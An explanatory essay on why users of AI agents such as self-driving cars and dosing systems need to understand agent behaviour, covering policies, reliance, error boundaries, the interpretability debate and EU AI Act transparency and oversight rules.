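# Explaining AI agents in high-stakes settings: why users of self-driving cars and prescribing systems need to understand their behaviour

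## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to understand its behaviour?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions in a changing situation to reach a goal. Each action alters the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Software that steers a car is an agent because every turn of the wheel changes where the car is when the software makes its next decision. Software that labels a photograph of a mole as harmless or suspicious is not an agent in this sense, because it gives one answer and stops.

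Agents now drive cars without a human driver and renew patients' prescriptions. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave "driving cars" and "prescribing drugs" as examples of high-stakes work in which people increasingly need to understand what agents do. For most users, understanding an agent's behaviour means being able to predict what it will do in different situations and where it is likely to fail. This doesn't require knowing how the software works internally.

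Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI agent, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes. The paper adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, which covers only systems that pursue goals through complex and consequential actions, in several domains, under limited outside control. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) use a much looser definition, which includes any system whose strategy one can formally capture or simulate. The looser definition is more useful here because it covers both a system that only proposes a dose for a doctor to approve and one that dispenses the drug itself, and it is a problem in both cases to anticipate what the system will do.

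### A small example: the dosing agent

In an invented example, an agent manages a patient's blood-pressure drug. Every morning it receives the patient's blood pressure (very high, high, in range or too low) and kidney function (healthy or weak), then picks a low, medium or high dose. Real treatment is far more complex, but the example has all the parts that the theory needs.

The *state* is the part of the agent's current situation that matters for choosing an action. Four pressure bands and two kinds of kidney function make eight states. The *actions* are the three doses. The agent cannot withhold the drug or call a doctor, however bad the readings become, because neither is among its actions.

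The *reward function* is the numerical score that the agent is built or trained to maximise. Suppose the designers award 1 point for each morning on which the pressure is in range, nothing when it is high or very high, and minus 10 when it is too low, since a patient whose pressure drops too far may faint and fall. Finally, the *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state (some papers call it a strategy). With eight states it fits in a small table:

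| Blood pressure | Healthy kidneys | Weak kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | High dose | Medium dose |
| High | Medium dose | Low dose |
| In range | Low dose | Low dose |
| Too low | Low dose | Low dose |

Kidney function matters because weak kidneys clear this drug slowly, so that a given dose acts like a larger one.

Today's dose affects more than tomorrow's reading, and a sensible policy has to take the later days into account. The *Q-value* of an action does this. It is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

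Q(s, a) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of p(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + V(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from then on under the policy. Many versions also use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, which the example leaves out.

Take a patient with healthy kidneys and high pressure who has a week of treatment left. Suppose that V is 5 when the next reading is in range, 4 when it is still high and 2 when it is too low. The Q-values then come out as follows:

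| Dose | Chance of "in range" | Chance of "high" | Chance of "too low" | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 |
| High | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−8) = 3.2 |

The agent gives the medium dose. The high dose is the most likely to produce a good reading tomorrow, but the agent ranks it last because it lowers the pressure too far one time in five.

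Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. Research uses agents not much bigger than this one. For example, Lage and colleagues used a simulator of HIV treatment in which the state consists of six biomarkers and the agent has four actions, one for each on-or-off combination of two drugs.

### How developers make agents, and why nobody can just read the policy

An agent can get its policy through *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, often in a simulator, and learns from the rewards that follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a standard method called Q-learning. After each step, the program adds the reward it received to the discounted best Q-value available in the new state, then moves its old estimate of the action's Q-value slightly towards that sum. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the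 action with the highest estimated Q-value.

Developers can also train an agent to imitate people, using recordings of human driving or doctors' past prescriptions. Such an agent takes the action that a person would probably have taken, and may have no reward function. More recently, developers have turned language models into agents by giving them tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and letting the model choose one step after another. These agents may not have the Q-values that several methods for explaining agents start from.

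Anyone can read the dosing agent's policy in a minute, but if the agent took twenty readings with ten levels each, there would be 10²⁰ states, too many for any table to hold. For large problems, developers therefore approximate the policy or the Q-values with a neural network, which gives an action for any state but contains no list of rules to look up. Driving is harder still because, as Amir and colleagues point out, an autonomous vehicle's states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the output of cameras, lidar and radar. Even a very experienced driver will never have encountered or considered many of these states, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Access to the design does not solve the problem either, because people find it hard to predict a system's behaviour from its logic, and the agent may divide up the world quite differently from a person.

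An agent's policy does not have to be opaque. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a policy in a readable form from the start, such as rules, a decision tree or an equation. Another 34 train a readable copy of an opaque policy, though the copy is informative only as far as it matches the original.

### Explaining one action, or describing the whole policy

Suppose a patient asks why the dosing agent gave her a medium dose this morning. The answer, that her pressure was high and her kidneys are healthy, is a *local explanation*, which explains why the agent took one particular action. A *global explanation* describes how the agent behaves across many situations. Amir and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a treatment policy. A local explanation might give the reasons for prescribing a particular medication to one patient, whereas a global summary would show patients in different medical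 states and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

The patient received a true answer, but she could still draw a false conclusion from it. For example, she would be wrong to tell a friend with weak kidneys that the agent treats high pressure with a medium dose. The explanation of her own case did not cover the other column of the table.

Amir and colleagues also distinguish explaining behaviour after the fact (*ex-post*) from describing it in advance (*ex-ante*). They found that most work up to 2019 explained single decisions in retrospect, and proposed adding summaries that show beforehand how an agent is likely to behave in a range of selected situations. They therefore pair local explanations with "after" and global ones with "before", which often matches practice but doesn't have to. For example, if the dosing agent submits each dose to a nurse with its reasons, the nurse gets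 a local explanation before the patient receives the dose. An auditor who reviews a year of the agent's prescriptions gets a global picture after the fact. Saulières adds a target between local and global, which is a particular sequence of steps, such as one patient's course of treatment.

The term "post-hoc" can mislead readers of this literature. In Saulières's survey, it describes an explanation that researchers produce after the agent has finished learning, which may well be before the action it explains.

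Methods made for one-off classifiers cannot be applied directly to agents. Some give a global view by selecting a varied set of cases and showing the model's label for each. But as Amir and colleagues argue, they leave out rewards and how one decision leads to the next situation. For the dosing agent, they would leave out why the high dose scores worst.

### Mental models

A user's *mental model* of an agent is what they believe about how it works and what it will do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a person interpret and predict the system, mentally simulate its operation, and recognise its limits. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, reviews earlier work that separates functional mental models, which concern how to use a system, from structural ones, which concern how it works. A nurse who has noticed that the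 dosing agent cuts the dose as pressure falls has a functional model. Knowing about the ten-point penalty would give her part of a structural one, and might let her guess correctly in cases she has never seen. There is some evidence that structural knowledge helps. In one experiment that the study reviews, people who were told how a music recommender worked formed more accurate models of it and were happier with its suggestions.

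Amir and colleagues cite research showing that people's mental models of systems are usually incomplete, oversimplified and unstable, and that people have trouble using them to predict what a system will do. Language-model agents may make this harder. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. The agent can read them, so the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

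Sanchez and colleagues also warn that researchers study mental models with methods ranging from interviews and drawings to prediction tests, and that the results are hard to compare because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. A prediction test is the most direct way to find out whether someone can anticipate an agent, because researchers show the person a new situation and ask what the agent will do.

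### Appropriate reliance

A person relies on an agent by taking its advice or by leaving it in control. *Appropriate reliance* means relying on the agent where it does better than the alternative and not where it does worse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), described failures of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and reduced the benefits these could have brought. Lee and See also distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. For example, a patient may distrust an automated renewal service but use it anyway because the next free appointment with a doctor is a month away.

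Researchers disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of it. Suppose the right dose of a drug is medium, but a doctor first thinks of a high dose, the agent also recommends a high dose, and the doctor prescribes it. On the traditional view, which ten of the studies used, this is over-reliance because the doctor followed bad advice. On the "appropriateness" view, which another ten used, the case does not count because the advice did not change the doctor's decision. The remaining two studies asked whether the technology's influence over the user does good or harm. The same behaviour can therefore receive different scores in different papers.

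All three views assume that a person receives advice and makes the final decision. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This setup suits a doctor with a recommendation on the screen, but it fits a passenger in a self-driving car badly. She never attempts a left turn herself before the car makes it, and she relies on the car by getting in, not by accepting or refusing each steering decision.

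### Who the user is

The word "user" covers people with different powers. A driver may have to take back control from a car, but a passenger in a driverless taxi does not. A clinician can overrule a recommended dose before the patient takes it. An operator may supervise several robots or vehicles from a distance, and a buyer, such as a hospital or a fleet company, chooses the system without operating it directly. Under EU law, a hospital that uses an AI system is a "deployer" but a patient at home is not, because the term covers people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

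Guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) divides users of medical software into lay people (including patients and carers), licensed professionals who are not physicians, general practitioners and specialists. It also grades the software by autonomy. The least autonomous software only helps someone decide. Supervised software acts without approval while a user watches and can stop it, and fully autonomous software affects treatment with no user intervention. The dosing agent could run the same policy at any of these grades, but what its users could do about a bad dose would depend on the grade.

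Experiments have covered little of this range. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and many gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when an error can do serious harm that is hard to reverse and there is little time to correct it. Regulators use similar tests. Under the IMDRF's scheme for medical software, as reported by the legal publisher JD Supra, a situation is critical when accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious consequences for health. Before the European Commission adds a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, *Article 7* requires it to weigh criteria that include how intense the harm could be, whether a human can override the system, and how easily the outcome can be reversed (harm to health or safety never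 counts as easily reversible).

The way agents are scored also accounts poorly for irreversible harm. The dosing agent adds up its points, so ten good mornings cancel one dangerous drop in blood pressure, even though they can't undo the harm to a patient who falls and breaks a hip. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which cannot make up for a crash however well they drive afterwards.

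## Why do users need to understand an agent that already performs well?

People who use an agent have to make decisions about it, even when it performs well. Suppose an agent makes the right decision 95% of the time, and the people who used to do the job managed 90%. The 95% is an average over many cases, and the right decision about the agent often depends on which cases make up the other 5% and what the agent does in them.

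### Four decisions that users face

According to Amir and colleagues, people need to know how an agent is likely to behave when they decide which of several agents to use, how to work alongside one, how much autonomy to give it, and whether to approve its strategy.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two versions of the dosing agent, and each gives the wrong dose in 5% of cases. One version spreads its errors evenly across patients, while the other makes nearly all of them in patients with weak kidneys. A kidney ward should buy the first version, but it couldn't tell that from the overall error rate. Amir and colleagues describe a more urgent choice, in which the operator of search-and-rescue robots must pick one of several systems for a mission after an earthquake. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) reported that short summaries of what agents do had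 helped people choose between them in preliminary work.

Someone who works alongside an agent needs to anticipate what it will do from moment to moment. Amir and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who can work better with a surgical robot if she is familiar with its strategy. She also needs to know the robot's weak points, because her own skill matters most there.

Users can give an agent more autonomy in some cases than in others. A clinic might let the dosing agent renew prescriptions by itself for patients with healthy kidneys, but require a doctor's approval for everyone else. This makes sense only if the clinic knows that the agent's errors are concentrated among patients with weak kidneys.

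Approving a strategy is the most demanding of these decisions because the approver accepts all the agent's later actions, including those in untested situations. A design fault can also be invisible in an accuracy score. When blood pressure is already too low, the dosing agent still gives a low dose because it cannot withhold the drug. The low dose would count as correct in a test that compares the agent's choice with the best of the three available doses. A doctor who saw the agent give a blood-pressure drug to a patient close to fainting would object immediately.

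### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the two ways people get reliance wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to monitor it. *Disuse* is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. The crew of the Royal Majesty misused their navigation system, and the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse. The paper uses a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who have to work with the result.

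Good performance can make misuse more likely. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research in which people with more trust in automation were less likely to notice its failures, and concludes that more capable systems are harder to supervise. For example, a nurse who checks 40 doses a day will see two errors a day if the agent errs once in 20 doses, but only one every 25 working days if it errs once in 1,000. In the second case, she will have little practice in recognising errors.

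Telling a nurse the agent's correct error rate solves only part of the problem. Lee and See distinguished the *calibration* of trust, which is how well it matches what the automation can do, from its *resolution*, which is how finely it varies with differences in that ability. A nurse who is 95% confident in every dose from an agent that is right 95% of the time has well-calibrated trust. But because she is equally confident in every dose, her trust has no resolution and doesn't help her decide which doses to check.

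### What it is worth to know where the errors are

In an invented example that shows how much resolution can matter, a dosing agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Forty of these errors fall in a group of 100 cases that a user can recognise, such as patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug. The user would be wrong in 10% of any cases she decided herself, twice the agent's overall rate.

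| Who decides | Agent's errors | User's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides all 1,000 cases | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The user decides all 1,000 cases | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The user takes over the 100 cases in the group | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The user takes over 100 cases at random | 45 | 10 | 55 |

A user who is worse than the agent overall removes 30 of its 50 errors if she takes over exactly the right group of cases. In that group, the agent is wrong 40% of the time and she is wrong 10% of the time. The agent errs in only about 1% of the other cases, so she should leave those to it. If she takes over the same number of cases at random, she adds more errors than she removes. A user who knew only the two overall error rates would sensibly never intervene, which avoids adding errors but leaves all 50 of the agent's in place.

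The example generously assumes that the user spots every case in the group before the patient takes the drug, that taking over requires no time, that all errors are equally bad, and that she errs no more often in the difficult group than elsewhere. If she recognised only half of the group and took over 50 unrelated cases by mistake, about 39 errors would remain. Cases that are hard for an agent may also be hard for people, and if she were wrong in 40% of the group, taking over would not reduce the number of errors. If the agent's 50 errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 cases, there would be no group worth taking over.

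### Can people learn where an agent errs?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied whether people can learn this from experience. They call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*, and they asked what makes one easy to learn.

In the experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the advice or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random so that workers could not learn to identify defects themselves and could earn a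 high score only by learning where Marvin failed.

On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. One worker's record shows how. Marvin failed on every small circle, whatever its colour. The worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on several small blue ones before learning to reject its advice on those too. After another mistake on a red circle, she worked out that colour made no difference. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

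Teams scored higher when one description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures than when it took two, such as "red and square" or "small and circle". People also learned more easily when Marvin failed on every object of a certain kind than when it failed on only most of that kind. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

These results probably overstate how well people would learn on a real ward. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition but removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out careless work, which may also have removed people who tried and did not learn. The workers found out after every round whether they had been right, whereas a doctor may not discover for weeks that a dose was wrong, if at all. Marvin also gave one-off recommendations, whereas a dosing agent's choice today affects the patient's condition tomorrow.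 The game does show that people can learn a simple error boundary, but they learn it by making mistakes. When the mistakes harm patients, it would be better to tell users about the boundary beforehand. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes doing this with "behavior descriptions", which are details of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases.

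Developers could also try to build agents whose errors are easier for users to learn, but there is little evidence on which kinds of error are easier. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When a better agent makes the team worse

What a user has learned about where an agent errs can become outdated when the developer updates the software. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still lower the performance of the person and the AI together if it changes the AI's behaviour in ways that conflict with the user's experience. They proposed measuring an update's *compatibility* as the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Ordinary training did not produce compatible updates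 on the three high-stakes tasks they tried, so they suggested adding a penalty during training for each new error.

In the dosing example, an update can improve the agent and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose it cuts the agent's errors from 50 to 40. Only 4 of the 40 fall in the old problem group, and the other 36 are scattered across the remaining 900 cases, in ones the old version got right. Nobody tells the user, so she keeps taking over the 100 cases in the group. She makes 10 errors there and the agent makes 36 elsewhere, so the total more than doubles, from 20 to 46. This is hard to see from the compatibility score, which is 96% because the new version is right in 914 of the 950 cases the old one got right.

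Telling the user about the update would help a little. She would stop taking over the group, because the agent is now better there than she is. But 40 errors would remain, twice as many as before the update, because there is no longer a recognisable group where her help is useful. So when an agent works with people, developers cannot judge an update by the agent's accuracy alone.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

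The philosopher Alex John London thinks that demands for explanation are often misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that medicine has never met the standard critics want to impose on AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to treat mood disorders for decades and are still not certain how it works. Evidence that patients improved was reason enough to prescribe both drugs. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce and check it.

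A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. Researchers discovered that the drugs were killing people only when they compared them with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

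In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam apply a similar argument to the explanations that AI tools produce. Some tools that read chest X-rays come with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If the map highlights the area of the lung where a doctor sees pneumonia, she will naturally assume that the software has recognised the pneumonia. But the map shows only which area influenced the result, not what in that area did so, and the doctor supplies that part of the explanation herself.

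Many explanations also come from a separate, simpler calculation that only approximates the model, so a doctor has to worry about errors in the explanation as well as in the advice. If a plausible explanation persuades her to accept a bad dose, the patient would have been better off if she had seen no explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing, including in hospitals other than the one where the developers built the system, and they warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use. They think explanations can still help developers and auditors look for faults in a system as a whole.

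This is a strong case against relying on explanations of how a system works or why it made one decision, but a much weaker one against telling users what an agent does and where it fails. Doctors who did not know how aspirin worked still knew that it could cause bleeding, and could avoid giving it to patients likely to bleed. Testing is also the obvious way to find out that an agent makes 40 of its 50 errors in one group of patients. London and Ghassemi's position is therefore compatible with much of what Amir and colleagues want, provided that someone gives users the test results in a form they can apply.

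### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, the explanation could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and users have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

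Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well.

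Rudin's argument is most persuasive for data like criminal or medical records, where people can understand what each column means. It's harder to write readable rules for the pixels of a car's camera, although she describes image models that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples. She also writes about single predictions, whereas agents make a series of decisions. Anyone can read the dosing agent's table of eight states, but it does not show what will happen to a patient over a month of treatment.

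### Takeovers, unfamiliar conditions and appeals

The three positions differ most in situations where a user has to do something about the agent's behaviour.

A takeover is one such situation. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 28 metres every second, so a driver who has to take control has no time to study an explanation. She must already know the conditions in which she is likely to have to take over, and testing the agent alone cannot show whether she knows them. In the dosing example, the same agent leads to 20 errors or 55, depending on which cases the user takes over. The best reply for London's side is to test the agent together with the people who will supervise it, which would give the most direct evidence. But a good result would depend on the supervisors knowing when to step in, so somebody would still have to teach them. A readable policy of the kind Rudin prefers could help in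 that training, but it would have to be short enough to remember, since Bansal's workers did worse with two patterns of failure than with one.

Many users can't take over from the agent. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls, and a patient whose prescriptions renew automatically may see only the tablets. The comparison with aspirin fits these users well. They mostly need to know whether the agent is safe for people like them, which good testing can show.

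Readable models have a clearer advantage in unfamiliar conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If doctors had used the model to send asthmatics home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

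The asthma rule would have improved the model's score on further records from the same hospitals, because it correctly predicted who survived. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. They also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it might contain. London could answer that the proper test is a trial in which doctors use the model to decide who goes home. Such a trial would have exposed the fault, but some asthmatic patients might have died. In this case, reading the model is a safer way to find an error than testing it, at least when the reader knows the field. Doctors would still need testing to find faults that look reasonable on paper, as the heart drugs did.

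In the third situation, a person wants to contest a decision. Suppose the dosing agent refuses to renew a patient's prescription. Hearing that the agent is right 95% of the time does not help her, because she believes her case is among the other 5%. She needs to know what the decision was based on so that she can point out, say, that the kidney test it used belongs to another patient. This is a difficulty for London and for Ghassemi and colleagues, whose arguments are about which systems to use, not what to tell someone who objects to a result. Their warning still applies, because an explanation that gives the wrong reason would lead her to challenge the wrong thing. Rudin's readable models are most useful here because anyone can put the corrected figure into the rule and see whether the answer changes.

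The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case of this kind, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an account is less than Rudin asks for, since a company can produce one for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, likewise insists that explanations under the AI Act must enable people to challenge AI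 decisions effectively.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act reflects both sides of this argument. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks to health and safety. They must also describe any changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed, which could warn users of some updates.

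Two items on the list are qualified. Providers must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", although with this information the dosing agent's user would have known which cases to take over. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Every provider therefore has to supply test results, but a provider of an opaque system may have few explanations to supply, which puts the law closer to Ghassemi and colleagues than to Rudin on this point.

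Article 14, also in the Commission's text, requires providers to supply a system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But a nurse who knows about this bias still doesn't know which of today's 40 doses is wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". He pointed out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

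*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation's decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The decision must have been based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the right's practical effect, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent.

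The original Act would have applied Articles 13 and 14 to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
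| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Decisions based on most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

The uncertainty about Article 86 arises because the amendment kept the article's general date of 2 August 2026 but postponed other rules until December 2027, including the one that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right to explanation. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave consumers the August 2026 date, but it was published before the amendment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation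 of the EU AI Act* does not settle the matter either, because its list of rules whose enforcement began in August 2026 does not include the right to explanation.

The standards are still mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Many existing systems will also be exempt from the new duties for some time, because the amended Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

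These rules leave large gaps for both self-driving cars and prescribing systems. Cars come under Section B of Annex I, and the amended Act applies only a few of its articles to products in that section. Articles 13 and 14 are not among them, so any similar duties have to come from vehicle law. Both articles do apply to an AI prescribing tool that counts as a high-risk medical device, and the law firm Reed Smith confirms in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that medical devices must comply by August 2028. But the Commission may limit these duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify how.

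Article 86 does not apply to most prescribing tools either. Annex III lists some uses in health care, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public services, but not the choice of a drug or dose. A patient who wants to know why an agent refused to renew her prescription would probably have to rely on the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions apply only if no person played a meaningful part in the refusal.

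## What do drivers, passengers and other road users need to know about a self-driving car?

Drivers, passengers and other road users need to know different things about a self-driving car. A driver who supervises the car needs to notice when it is about to make a mistake, because she can still brake. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't brake, but she can decide whether to get in, where to get out and when to call for help. Pedestrians, police officers and school-bus drivers did not choose to use the car, and they have to guess what it will do mostly from how it moves.

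The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation on a scale that partly reflects these differences. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, she may look away but must take over when the car alerts her. At Level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within the conditions its developer designed it for, such as certain streets or kinds of weather.

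Level 2 systems are gradually taking over the consumer market, according to Wang, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Awareness to Intent*. Level 4 cars are much rarer and mostly work as taxis. The best-known operator, Waymo, is a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026) puts its whole fleet at 4,488 vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo's cars also used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, until the company took them off the freeways in all five areas in November 2026.

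### Drivers who may have to take over

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues studied what a car should tell its driver. They put 64 people in a driving simulator that sometimes braked by itself. Before it braked, the car told each group what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or neither. People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose the message customers liked most would therefore not have chosen the safest one.

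The stated reason probably helped because it was about the road. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can look for the obstacle and get ready to steer, whereas "The car is braking" describes something she is about to feel anyway.

The car in this experiment had detected the obstacle, but in a *silent failure*, the car misses a hazard and gives no warning, so it has no explanation to announce. Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help drivers catch such failures. Each of the 48 participants sat in a moving simulator and met six hazards that the car was about to hit, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no display. A second saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, a third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next few seconds, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard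 had no box around it, or the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. A driver could spot the problem by comparing the display with the road.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the events, but with an average of only 1.1 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time. Darkness made successful takeovers less likely and reduced the time to spare by about 0.6 seconds. Drivers also had about a second less when a hazard was hidden at first than when it was in plain view.

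The displays affected awareness and trust differently. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situational awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7, but they did not trust the car significantly more. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 91, and the two displays together raised it by about 21. Neither the planned path nor the combined display raised awareness significantly in the same analysis. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display may have given drivers too much to look at.

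Participants rated the car after each failure, so the drivers who could see the planned path were putting more trust in a car that had just been about to hit something. This gain in trust is a harm by Lee and See's standard of calibrated trust.

The evidence that the displays improved takeovers is indirect. In the study's statistical model, all three displays raised awareness, and drivers with higher awareness took over successfully more often. No display had a significant effect on takeovers other than through awareness. For the planned path, the estimated benefit through awareness (0.33 on the model's scale) is cancelled out by the estimated remaining effect (−0.34, though this figure is very uncertain). The boxes are more promising, with an estimated benefit through awareness of 0.43 and a remaining effect of 0.01.

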